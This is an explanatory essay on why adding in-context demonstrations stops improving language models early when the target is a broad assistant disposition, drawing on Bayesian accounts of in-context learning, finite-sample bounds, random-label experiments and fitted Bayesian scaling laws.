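# Why more demonstrations stop helping when the target is a broad behavioral disposition

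## In-context demonstrations and broad behavioral dispositions

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behavior caused by the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). People usually produce it with demonstrations, which are examples of requests and desired responses placed in the prompt before the actual request. On some narrow tasks, such as sorting messages into dozens of categories, accuracy keeps rising over hundreds of demonstrations. When the demonstrations show how a general assistant behaves, the gains tend to stop much sooner. The reason matters to anyone who hopes to give a model a character or a set of values through examples alone.

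### Base models and demonstrations

Language models are first pretrained to predict how text continues, using a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained. A base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer people. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) typed questions directly into a small base model from Meta's Llama-2 family, and the model produced repetitive, meaningless text.

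Demonstrations make use of a model's tendency to continue text. For example, a prompt might contain the lines "The soup was cold: negative" and "We stayed until closing time: positive", then end with "The waiter forgot us twice:". The most likely next word is "negative", and a decent base model will supply it even though the prompt never states that the task is to label sentiment. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab distinguishes four things that such examples convey: the kind of input to expect, the possible outputs, the relation between the two, and the format.

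A demonstration for an assistant has the same structure but a longer answer. The prompt might contain a question about whether potted basil will survive the winter outdoors, followed by a reply that frost will probably kill it, that a sunny windowsill is safer, and that the answer depends on the local climate, which the writer doesn't know. A new question follows, about how to contest a parking fine. The demonstration is meant to get the model to answer in the same manner, helpful and frank about missing information, even though parking fines have nothing to do with basil.

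Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the technique famous with GPT-3, an OpenAI model. They typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, because that was how many fit in a prompt of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Later models accept far longer prompts, which made many-shot work possible, with dozens to thousands of demonstrations at once. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognizes one it met in pretraining. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, call these skill learning and skill recognition. The difference matters here because recognition could plausibly finish after a few examples, while learning might need many.

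### How a disposition differs from a narrow task

Philosophers explain dispositions by what happens under certain conditions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard case, a soluble thing dissolves when someone puts it in water. Fragility is less clear-cut because a fragile thing may shatter or crack, and it is unclear whether splintering counts. Honesty and helpfulness are much less clear-cut than fragility. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) defines behavioral dispositions as the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. A general assistant responds in a wider range of contexts, so its dispositions are tendencies that shape responses across many kinds of situation.

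The most obvious difference between a broad disposition like honesty and a task like sentiment labeling is the range of inputs. In sentiment labeling, the inputs are mostly short opinions, but an honest assistant has to be honest about medicine, its own abilities, and a poem the user is proud of. Any set of demonstrations shows the behavior in only some of these situations, and the range of situations it includes is its coverage.

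The two tasks also differ in how many outputs are acceptable. The restaurant review has one right label out of two, while the basil question has thousands of good answers. Two excellent assistants could consistently answer such a question differently, one asking where the user lives before answering and the other answering at once with a caveat. Both count as helpful and honest. A demonstration written by either reflects the disposition they share, but also habits that nobody meant to specify.

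Scoring gets harder as a result. A program can score sentiment labels by counting matches, but scoring a disposition takes a human or machine judge, and judges disagree. Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action, and asked ten people per dilemma which action they preferred. On some dilemmas the ten split evenly, leaving no majority for a model's answer to match. A model's score on such a dilemma depends partly on who the raters were.

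The last difference is how much the model has already learned in pretraining. Base models have been trained on a great deal of text by and about helpful, honest people, and Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a wide range of such characters. A narrow task can be quite new to the model. For example, it can't learn from web text that one insurer files water damage under code 14. But some narrow tasks, such as sentiment classification and school mathematics, are already familiar. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), hundreds of worked mathematics problems in the prompt did slightly worse than eight. Eight problems can't cover every type of question, so the model was presumably drawing on pretraining for the rest. The paper recommends many-shot prompts for adapting a model to specific tasks, not for general ones that pretraining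 already covers well.

Researchers dispute whether language models have stable dispositions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) takes the skeptical side. In one of its examples, a model that always picks the option labeled B appears to like risk whenever B is the gamble. *EigenBench* (2025) offers evidence for stable dispositions. It gave five models five different personas through instructions in the prompt and scored the values expressed in their answers. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for the other 21%. A prompt can therefore change a model's behavior substantially without erasing the differences between models. The study of demonstrations requires only a pattern in what a model writes that holds up across situations, not a trait hidden inside the model. The skeptics'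 point is that such patterns need careful measurement.

### Assistants made by prompting

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, were among the first to build an assistant with in-context demonstrations. They wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless. By their definitions, a helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it needs. An honest model gives accurate information with appropriate uncertainty and doesn't misrepresent its abilities. A harmless model avoids offense and refuses to help with dangerous acts. Their prompt was 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before any of the tests existed.

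The tests used about two hundred questions, each with a better and a worse response, and measured which response the model favored. The prompt raised the scores, and larger models did better with it than smaller ones. They improved even on harmlessness, although the assistant never refused anything in the 14 conversations, so the models had no refusals to copy. The result fits better with the idea that the conversations indicated a kind of character, and that refusing to help with dangerous things was part of that character.

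Human raters slightly preferred models with all 14 conversations to models with just one, so the additional conversations seem to have helped. The comparison covered only two lengths, so it can't show where between 1 and 14 the benefit tailed off. The same raters saw little difference between a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and one with 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two were equally capable, and attributed the result to the raters' training and incentives. Ratings can stay flat even when a model improves if the raters can't detect the improvement.

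They also expected prompting to have significant limits. A prompt might only lead a model to imitate some blend of its training text, producing a character that seems honest but offers to book a flight the model cannot book.

*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) gave its name to the method of making a base model act as an assistant through its prompt alone. Han explains that a base model may respond to a question with more questions because it has learned from web pages, which often list related questions without answers. For each test request, Han's system searched a pool of 9,716 requests with ready-made responses and placed about nine of the most similar ones in the prompt of a base Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 then compared the output with that of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Llama-2 won 11.4% of the comparisons with no demonstrations and 78.4% with nine,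 about the same as a model of equal size after training on roughly 9,000 examples.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Han drew the demonstrations at random instead of by similarity, and the win rate was 62.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the model any assistant-like exchanges at all, and about 15 more points came from showing it relevant ones. The model's behavior was still inconsistent. When a user asked for a brutal roast with swearing, it sometimes declined and sometimes wrote a vicious one. Han suspected that the demonstrations caused this, because they included refusals of rude requests alongside compliance with harmless ones.

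Huang and colleagues later tested the formatting, written rules and three demonstrations in such prompts in every combination. Every combination with the demonstrations outscored every one without them across all three sizes of Llama-2, and the smallest model with demonstrations outscored the largest without them.

Marks and colleagues treat the 14-conversation prompt as the older way to get a rudimentary assistant. Developers now also change the model's weights. Instruction fine-tuning, the simplest form, trains the model on requests and good responses, and further training then rewards the better answers. The effect of demonstrations is still easier to isolate in base models, because a trained assistant already has much of the disposition that the demonstrations are supposed to convey.

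### Three shapes of a flat curve

A learning curve shows a model's score against the number of demonstrations. Its plateau is the part where further demonstrations bring no measurable gain. Curves flatten in different ways, and calling them all plateaus can obscure the differences.

A curve can flatten because the model has already reached the maximum score. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a judge model rated answers on several qualities, with 5 as the top mark. The largest Llama-2, given rules, formatting and three demonstrations, scored 5.00 for safety, so a fourth demonstration could not have raised that score even if it had improved the model's behavior. In such a case the limit comes from the test, and scores on harder questions might still rise with more demonstrations.

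The curve can also level off below a score that is known to be attainable. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) saw this with assistant behavior, where adding more demonstrations of the same kind stopped raising scores after the first 10 to 30. Recognizing this pattern requires a reference point, such as the same model's score after fine-tuning.

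Performance sometimes rises, peaks and then falls as demonstrations are added. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern for every model it covers, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), added demonstrations helped at first, but as the prompt grew, accuracy fell below its level with no demonstrations. If the extra demonstrations had merely stopped adding information, the score would have stayed level, so a fall suggests that the long prompt itself does some harm. If an experiment stops near the peak, its results will look like an ordinary plateau.

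### Why an early plateau is puzzling

Performance can level off after fewer demonstrations when the target is a broad behavioral disposition than when it is a narrow task, such as choosing between two labels by a rule. This is surprising because a general assistant's behavior involves countless choices, in situations that no short list of demonstrations could cover, so one would expect additional examples to keep helping for longer. *AdapShot* (2026), reviewing earlier many-shot experiments, describes substantial gains from hundreds of demonstrations, with continued improvement particularly on tasks that have many labels.

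Breadth alone can't explain why scores level off, because the contrast has exceptions on both sides. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), scores on algebra problems, a very narrow task, stabilized at around 10 demonstrations and mostly declined past 50. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), performance on open-ended datasets tended to keep improving from 4 demonstrations to 128, probably because their longer answers carry more information.

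Part of the difficulty is that a single score combines several things. Demonstrations may select a disposition, so that the model responds as a helpful assistant instead of writing text like a forum thread. They may also specify the disposition's details, such as when to refuse a rude request. Once the disposition is in place, the model may still perform poorly, since being willing to help with algebra doesn't make it able to do algebra. These can improve at different rates, and a benchmark may measure only one of them.

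Probability theory describes how quickly evidence selects among possibilities. Suppose a driver in an unfamiliar city turns on the radio at random times and wonders whether the station plays jazz or classical music. The city has four classical stations for every jazz station, so her prior, the weight she gives each possibility before hearing anything, is 4 to 1 for classical. Then she hears a saxophone. The likelihood is how probable that observation would be under each possibility. If a saxophone is ten times as probable on a jazz station, this likelihood ratio of ten multiplies the odds for jazz, which become 10 to 4, or 71%. The updated weight is the posterior. A second saxophone on another day raises it to 96%, and a third to 99.6%. After that, even a hundred more would add less than half a percentage point.

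Not every moment of jazz has a saxophone in it, so some observations provide more evidence than others. To measure how quickly the evidence builds up on average, we take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that successive pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying, and average it over what the jazz station actually plays. The result is the KL divergence of jazz from classical, which is the average evidence per observation that separates the two. It is large here, so a few observations are enough to tell them apart. Between two jazz stations with nearly identical playlists it would be close to zero, and the driver could listen for weeks without knowing which one she had. She would be sure within the first few days that it was jazz, but listening would not teach her to play the saxophone. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit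 Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model reading demonstrations is in much the same position as the driver.

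## How Bayesian inference selects a behavior from examples

A Wikipedia biography stays a biography throughout, giving a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts each next word better once it has inferred what kind of page the text comes from. Xie and colleagues proposed that models learn to make this inference in pretraining and also make it when the text is a list of demonstrations, so they don't need to be trained specifically to learn from examples. They turned the proposal into a theorem, and its conditions are a good guide to when a few demonstrations should be enough.

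### From documents to demonstrations

In their account of pretraining, every document begins with a latent concept, an unobserved source of the text, written θ. Each concept has a prior probability, p(θ), roughly its share of the pretraining documents. The concept generates the words through a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states, such as "name" or "nationality", and produces one token at each step. Concepts differ in their probabilities of moving from one state to another. Under the biography concept, for instance, a nationality usually follows a name.

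A prompt contains n demonstrations of a single concept, θ*, separated by a delimiter such as a line break, and ends with an input that has no answer. In the paper's example, the demonstrations are "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the final input is "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

The model can't see θ*, so it has to allow for every concept that might have produced the prompt:

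p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. It is the sum of each concept's prediction weighted by that concept's posterior probability after the prompt. When nearly all the posterior weight is on one concept, the sum is close to that concept's prediction. A model that predicts text well will therefore behave as though it had chosen a task, without a separate step for choosing one. The derivation assumes that the model matches the pretraining distribution exactly, which no real model does.

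### Why the wrong concepts drop out

By Bayes' rule, a concept's posterior weight is proportional to its prior times the probability of the whole prompt under that concept. Dividing every weight by the prompt's probability under the right concept leaves the proportions unchanged and makes the comparison easier to follow. Xie and colleagues define

r_n(θ) = (1/n) · log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

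which is the log of the likelihood ratio, averaged over the n demonstrations. Undoing the logarithm, the weight of concept θ is proportional to p(θ) · exp(n · r_n(θ)).

For the right concept, the likelihood ratio is 1, so r_n is 0 and the exponential factor stays at 1 however long the prompt gets. Under a wrong concept, the demonstrations are less probable on average, and r_n settles near some negative number as n grows. If that number is −0.8, the factor is about 0.02 after 5 demonstrations, 0.0003 after 10 and one in nine million after 20. The prior doesn't change, so even a wrong concept that starts with a thousand times the prior of the right one becomes negligible after 20 demonstrations.

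If the demonstrations were clean, independent samples, r_n would settle at minus the KL divergence between the right concept and the wrong one. But the joins between demonstrations in a prompt are improbable text, since no real biography goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". If a join is less probable under the right concept than under a wrong one, it counts as evidence for the wrong one. Each new demonstration adds another join, so the misleading evidence can grow as fast as the real evidence, and a longer prompt won't average it out.

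The theorem therefore needs a condition, which the paper calls distinguishability. If each demonstration is k tokens long, then for every wrong concept θ,

KL₁(θ*‖θ) + KL₂(θ*‖θ) + … + KL_k(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Each term on the left is the average evidence against θ in one token of a demonstration, given the tokens before it. The right side is the largest amount of misleading evidence that one join could contribute. The term ε_start covers the abrupt start of a demonstration. The term ε_delim covers the delimiter, and it is large if some concepts are much more likely than others to produce line breaks.

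If this condition and a few regularity assumptions hold, the model's top answer converges to the most probable answer under θ* as n goes to infinity (Theorem 1). In that limit, its error rate is the lowest any predictor could achieve. When some wrong concept is too close to θ* to satisfy the condition, a companion theorem shows that the remaining error shrinks as the demonstrations get longer.

Length also matters in the main condition, because a longer demonstration adds terms to the left side while the right side stays fixed. A labeled review ends in a single word, whereas an assistant's reply may run to two hundred. The reply should therefore carry more evidence about its source, which is a reason to expect assistant prompts to flatten early. But the advantage is smaller than the word count suggests, because only words that are more likely from one source than another count as evidence,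 and most of the words in an answer about potted basil would be about as probable from a gardening forum.

Another assumption matters even more for dispositions. Xie and colleagues assume well-specification, meaning that the prompt concept is one of the concepts in the pretraining mixture. For an assistant prompt, this means that the pretraining text contains a source that writes the way the desired assistant should. The theorem does not cover misspecification, where no such source exists.

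### A synthetic test

Because nobody can list the concepts in a real pretraining corpus, Xie and colleagues generated an artificial corpus, the Generative In-Context Learning dataset (GINC). It has five equally probable concepts and 1,000 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, and LSTMs, an older type that reads one token at a time. The test prompts contained 0 to 64 demonstrations of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens each, with 2,500 prompts for each combination of number and length. The correct answer was always the most probable one under the prompt's concept, so a perfect predictor would have scored 100%.

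Accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations, as the theory predicts, but it differed widely between models. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens, in the version of the dataset with the smallest vocabulary, a 4-layer Transformer reached 60%, a 12-layer one 81%, a 16-layer one 85% and the LSTM 96%. The LSTM's score shows that the prompts contained enough evidence. The 4-layer Transformer's 40% error rate was therefore a limit of the model, and there is little reason to think that more demonstrations would have removed most of it. The 12-layer and 16-layer Transformers predicted held-out pretraining text equally well, so the theory doesn't explain the difference in their accuracy.

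In other runs, the researchers removed structure from the pretraining data. A Transformer pretrained on a single concept had a flat learning curve, since there was nothing to select. A Transformer pretrained on random sequences containing every possible pair of neighboring tokens also failed to learn in context. The researchers then gave a normally trained model prompts from five concepts that were not in its pretraining data, and in-context learning failed again, even with the longest prompts. When well-specification is violated in this way, the curve stays low from the start, whereas the assistant curves rise before they level off.

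Some results fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, although order should matter little when the demonstrations are independent. In a variant with more predictable text, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that a prompt's unnatural layout is distracting at first.

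Large models also handle novel tasks better than the GINC models did. The Stanford AI Lab post describes an artificial task in which the correct label for a sport was an animal and the correct label for a vegetable was a sport. GPT-3 learned the task almost perfectly from demonstrations, although such a mapping is very unlikely to occur in web text. The post suggests that a concept may consist of several latent parts, such as grammar and meaning, which a model can combine in new ways. If so, well-specification is a looser requirement than it first appears. An assistant might be able to combine a surgeon's bluntness with a kindergarten teacher's patience even if nobody in the pretraining text wrote that way.

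### How quickly selection happens

Theorem 1 describes a limit, so we can't use it to determine whether a model gets close after 10 demonstrations or after 10,000. In a small example that illustrates the speed, a base model assigns probability to only two sources for the text after a question. A helpful assistant gives the desired kind of response with probability 0.9, and a forum thread gives it with probability 0.3. The assistant has a prior of 0.05 and the forum thread has a prior of 0.95. With no demonstrations, the probability of the desired response is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.33.

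Every demonstration in the prompt shows the desired response. That response is three times as probable from the assistant as from the forum, so each demonstration triples the odds in favor of the assistant.

| Demonstrations | Odds for the assistant | Posterior for the assistant | Probability of the desired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
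| 10 | 59,049 to 19 | 0.9997 | 0.8998 |

The next 90 demonstrations together add less than 0.001, because the probability can't go above 0.9. That limit depends on how well the model performs as the assistant. If its version of a helpful assistant fails one request in ten, it will still fail those requests when it is completely certain that it should be a helpful assistant. Raising the limit requires a more capable model or a better character for the demonstrations to select.

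The prior has little influence on when the curve flattens. Coming within 0.001 of the ceiling takes 9 demonstrations with a prior of 0.05 and 19 with a prior of one in a million, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against the behavior. Zhao and colleagues found that assistant behavior plateaued after 10 to 30 demonstrations. This is fairly weak evidence for the Bayesian account, because the account predicts a plateau at about that point under a wide range of priors.

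Similarity between the sources has a much bigger effect. If the forum gave the desired response with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3, the model would need about 65 demonstrations to come within 0.001 of the ceiling. It would also have less room to improve, since it would start at 0.805. Benchmark noise could easily hide a rise of less than ten points spread over 65 demonstrations, and an experimenter might report that performance was flat from the beginning.

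The example assumes that every demonstration is a good one. If the demonstrations were a random sample of the assistant's actual output, one in ten would be a lapse, and the forum is seven times as likely as the assistant to produce a lapse. The average evidence per demonstration would then drop from 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to 0.79, which is the KL divergence between the two sources. People who write demonstrations normally leave the lapses out, so selection is somewhat faster than it would be with a random sample.

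### A guarantee for a finite prompt

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved the first general result for a finite number of demonstrations. It holds for mixtures of any kind of source, not only hidden Markov models, and it allows for a model that has learned the pretraining distribution imperfectly. The heart of the proof is a bound on how many demonstrations will push the likelihood ratio of a wrong concept below a small threshold ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ. The larger of these two numbers is enough:

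16 · T² · log²(1/c₂) · log(1/δ) / Δ²

2 · log(1/ε) / (Δ − 8 · log(1/(c₁c₂)))

Here T is the length of a demonstration in tokens, and Δ is the smallest KL divergence between the right concept and any wrong one. The constant c₁ measures how close two passages separated by a line break are to being independent, where 1 means complete independence. The constant c₂ is a lower bound on the probability of any token in any context. The expression containing T² allows for an unlucky draw of demonstrations, and the one containing ε is the time the evidence needs to build up. The bound requires Δ to be larger than 8 · log(1/(c₁c₂)), although the paper's main theorem omits the 8.

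To predict well, a wrong concept's likelihood ratio must be small compared with both the prior of the right concept and the gap in probability between the best answer and the alternatives. The prior therefore enters the bound, but again only through its logarithm. Wies and colleagues conclude that, if the gap is wide enough, the number of demonstrations needed to get close to the lowest possible error is polynomial in the required accuracy and confidence, which computer scientists would call efficient learning.

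The bound is far too loose to predict where a real curve will flatten. Under the paper's assumptions, Δ can never exceed T · log(1/c₂), so the expression with T² can never fall below 16 · log(1/δ). With a 5% chance of failure, that comes to 48 demonstrations even when the concepts are as different as possible, compared with 9 in the two-concept example. The requirement on Δ is also severe. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor c₂ can't be higher than 1 in 50,000, so each demonstration would have to supply more than 86 nats of evidence on average. A short review with a label probably wouldn't supply that much, though a long reply might. The result is still useful for showing that more demonstrations are needed when the concepts are similar, and only slightly more when the right concept is rare.

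### Why breadth alone predicts a later plateau

The analysis so far treats the possible sources as separate items on a list. It changes if they vary continuously, as with an assistant that can be slightly more formal, slightly more cautious or slightly quicker to ask a question back. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) covers both cases. It measures predictions by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what came next. The excess log loss is how much higher this is, on average, than the log loss of a predictor that knew the true source.

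If the possible sources can be listed, the learner's total excess log loss over all future observations is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true source. This bound is 3.0 nats for a prior of 0.05 and 13.8 nats for a prior of one in a million. Because the total is so small, the learner must incur most of it early or in amounts too small to notice.

With d continuous parameters, the total excess log loss has no upper limit. Hutter explains that after n observations, a learner can typically estimate each parameter to within about 1/√n, so the region of settings that still fit the data has a volume proportional to (1/√n)^d. The logarithm of (1/√n)^d is −(d/2) · ln n, so the total grows as (d/2) · ln n, plus a constant that depends on the prior and on how smoothly the predictions vary with the parameters.

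Bertrand Clarke proved the result and identified the constant in his 1989 doctoral thesis, *Asymptotic cumulative risk and Bayes risk under entropy loss, with applications*, which Andrew Barron supervised. The two published it in 1990. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) still cites it as the known rate for an ordinary model with d parameters.

If the total grows as (d/2) · ln n, the next observation adds d/(2n), the slope of that curve. Barron and Hengartner (1998), in *Information theory and superefficiency*, state this rate for efficient estimators and show that no estimator can achieve a faster one except on a negligible set of parameter values. The decline is slow because halving the excess takes twice as many demonstrations, whereas in the two-concept example each demonstration divides the odds against the assistant by three.

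For a task with 2 parameters, the formula gives an excess of 0.05 nats per demonstration after 20 demonstrations. With 100 parameters, reaching the same excess takes 1,000 demonstrations. The formula describes large samples and isn't reliable when there are fewer demonstrations than parameters, but it is clear enough that more parameters require more demonstrations. An assistant's manner surely has more adjustable features than a rule for labeling reviews. If a model had to estimate each feature from the prompt, improvement should level off later for assistant behavior than for sentiment labeling, but the experiments on assistants found an early plateau.

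To explain that plateau, the Bayesian account must therefore also assume that the model's prior is concentrated on a few assistant-like characters, each with most of its features already set. This is plausible because, in ordinary text, people who answer strangers' questions in full sentences also tend to be polite and to mention exceptions, so evidence for one of these habits is evidence for the rest. A few demonstrations can then select the whole set of habits at the exponential rate. Further demonstrations would still adjust the details at something like the d/(2n) rate, but characters that share these habits respond much alike, so there is little left to gain. Log loss also counts every word of a reply, so it can keep falling while a judge who rates helpfulness sees no difference.

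### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

The premise is testable. If the model already has a behavior in its prior, the demonstrations only need to identify it, so most of the benefit should come from the first few, even if they are inaccurate. If the behavior is missing from the prior, learning it should require accurate demonstrations, and performance should keep improving as more are added.

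In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each making predictions in two ways, for 12 setups in total. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations per prompt. In one condition, they replaced every correct answer in the demonstrations with a random one from the same set of options, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". A conventional learning algorithm would learn nothing from such data, but the language models lost between 0 and 5 points in nearly every setup. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models still did better than with no demonstrations.

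Accuracy depended more on whether the prompt looked like the task. In most setups, it fell by 3 to 16 points when Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source. When the models had to produce the label, replacing the usual labels with random English words lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points. The models apparently used the demonstrations to identify the task, such as sentiment analysis, and then relied on what they had already learned about it. Wies and colleagues interpret the result the same way, and their own guarantee still holds when the labels are randomly wrong.

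When Min and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, four clearly improved scores over none, but scores hardly rose beyond eight, whether the labels were correct or random. They suggest that a model can recover the format, the kind of input and the set of labels from very little data, and that large amounts of data help mainly with learning how inputs relate to labels. Scores on these narrow tasks leveled off about as early as assistant behavior does, so a task's familiarity to the model seems to predict an early plateau better than its breadth does.

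Random labels can show that recognizing a task is enough for a decent score, but not what a model does when it has something new to learn. To test that, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed any description of the task. A positive review might be 1 and a negative one 0, and the assignment changed at random from one test question to the next. The model couldn't have learned the assignment in pretraining, so any success required learning it from the prompt. They call this task learning, to distinguish it from task recognition, which random labels measure. The experiment covered 16 classification datasets, three model families with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and prompts with up to 32 demonstrations.

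With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat as demonstrations were added and models got larger. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 8 demonstrations, scored about 10 points above random guessing. With abstract labels, small models improved little with more demonstrations, while large models improved steadily. The percentages below are for the largest GPT-3 model on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Random labels: 8 | 16 | 32 | Abstract labels: 8 | 16 | 32 |
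|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in tweets | 56 | 56 | 57 | 55 | 60 | 64 |
| Stance on atheism | 34 | 34 | 29 | 33 | 42 | 51 |
| Stance on feminism | 40 | 29 | 28 | 40 | 44 | 49 |
| Inference between sentences | 40 | 46 | 43 | 39 | 49 | 52 |

Each figure comes from only 150 test questions, so it could easily be off by four points in either direction, but the pattern is consistent. The two conditions are level at 8 demonstrations, and by 16 the model does better with abstract labels on all four datasets. If this model does start to gain more from learning than from recognition, it does so somewhere between 8 and 16 demonstrations. Results for smaller models are mixed. Pan and colleagues report that these models mostly did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, but by 16 demonstrations the second-largest GPT-3 model did better with abstract labels on three of these four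 datasets.

On both stance datasets, the model scored 37% with 32 demonstrations and correct, ordinary labels, well below its scores with abstract labels. One possible reason is that words like "true" and "false" came with expectations from pretraining that didn't fit these datasets, while the numbers used as abstract labels came with none. A strong prior speeds up selection when it contains the target, but may hinder selection when it contains only something similar.

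These findings qualify those of Min and colleagues, who worked mostly with smaller models and 16 demonstrations. In larger models with longer prompts, the gap between correct and random labels widened because only correct labels kept helping. All models in both studies date from 2023 or earlier. Since larger models learned better from the prompt, today's much more capable models probably learn more from it, and they may keep improving on unfamiliar tasks over a larger number of demonstrations.

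Neither study tested a disposition. They support the claim that recognition finishes within about 8 demonstrations when the target is familiar, but they don't show whether a helpful, honest assistant is familiar to a base model. The best sign that it is still comes from Askell and colleagues, whose 14 conversations improved models' harmlessness scores even though none contained a refusal. Pan and colleagues also concede that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the demonstrations to some abstract pattern from pretraining. In that case, learning and recognition would differ in degree, depending on how specific a pattern the model already has.

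A single prompt can demonstrate both behavior that pretraining covers well and behavior that it doesn't cover. For example, an insurer might want an assistant to be courteous and frank, which pretraining covers well, and to use the company's own claim codes, which are new to the model. Going by the evidence from classification tasks, the assistant's manner should level off after about ten demonstrations, but its use of the codes should keep improving as long as new ones appear in the prompt. A benchmark that scored only manner would show a plateau even while the assistant was still learning codes.

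## Learning curves fitted to real models

Results on classification tasks suggest that learning curves for familiar behavior flatten early, but personality resembles a general disposition more than classification labels do. Two research groups have fitted Bayesian formulas to language models' learning curves, including curves for questions about personality. The fitted values estimate how probable a behavior was before any demonstrations and how much evidence each demonstration added. Either can make a curve flatten early.

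### A scaling law built from Bayes' rule

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to some quantity, in this case the number of demonstrations, n. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived one from Bayes' rule. The version they use in practice divides the possible sources of the demonstrations into the right one and all the others. It gives the probability of the next demonstration as

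[ρ⁺ · (P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻ · (P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺ · (P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻ · (P⁻)^(Kn)]

Here ρ⁺ is the prior of the right source and P⁺ is the probability of a demonstration under it, while ρ⁻ and P⁻ are the same quantities for the other sources. The curve starts at a weighted average of P⁺ and P⁻ and levels off at P⁺. With K = 1, a prior of 0.05 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the formula reproduces the numbers for the assistant and the forum thread.

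K is the efficiency coefficient. Demonstrations vary in length and in how much they reveal, so Arora and colleagues let each one count as more or less than a single Bayesian update. The formula implies that the log of the posterior odds is

log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + n · K · log(P⁺/P⁻)

Halving K therefore doubles the number of demonstrations needed to reach any given posterior, but it doesn't change where the curve starts or ends. The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical, so the formula describes an average curve and can't predict how a model will respond to a particular set of examples.

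Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models trained on GINC, an artificial corpus created by Xie and colleagues. They compared it with three formulas that have no Bayesian derivation. The first is a power law, under which the gap between the current log loss and its final level shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of demonstrations, n, doubles. The second is a bounded power law, which also levels off when n is small. The third is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of n.

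The table shows each formula's typical error as a fraction of the average probability, so 0.05 means a miss of about 5%.

| Formula | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error on the remaining 95% when fitted to the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |

All four laws fit a complete curve about equally well, with the logistic law slightly ahead. The Bayesian law did best at forecasting, which is a harder test because a flexible formula can fit the beginning of a curve and still miss the rest.

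That lead is fragile. When the researchers fitted the formulas to only the first 20% of each curve, the Bayesian law was best for the two smallest models and slightly behind for the three larger ones. A version of the Bayesian law with a separate probability for every pair of sources had the worst forecasting error of all, 0.1820, so much of the advantage seems to come from having few numbers to fit rather than from Bayes' rule alone.

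A better reason to use the Bayesian law is that its fitted parameters can be interpreted. GINC's five sources are equally common, and the fitted priors were roughly equal. K also rose with the length of the demonstrations, as it should if longer demonstrations carry more evidence.

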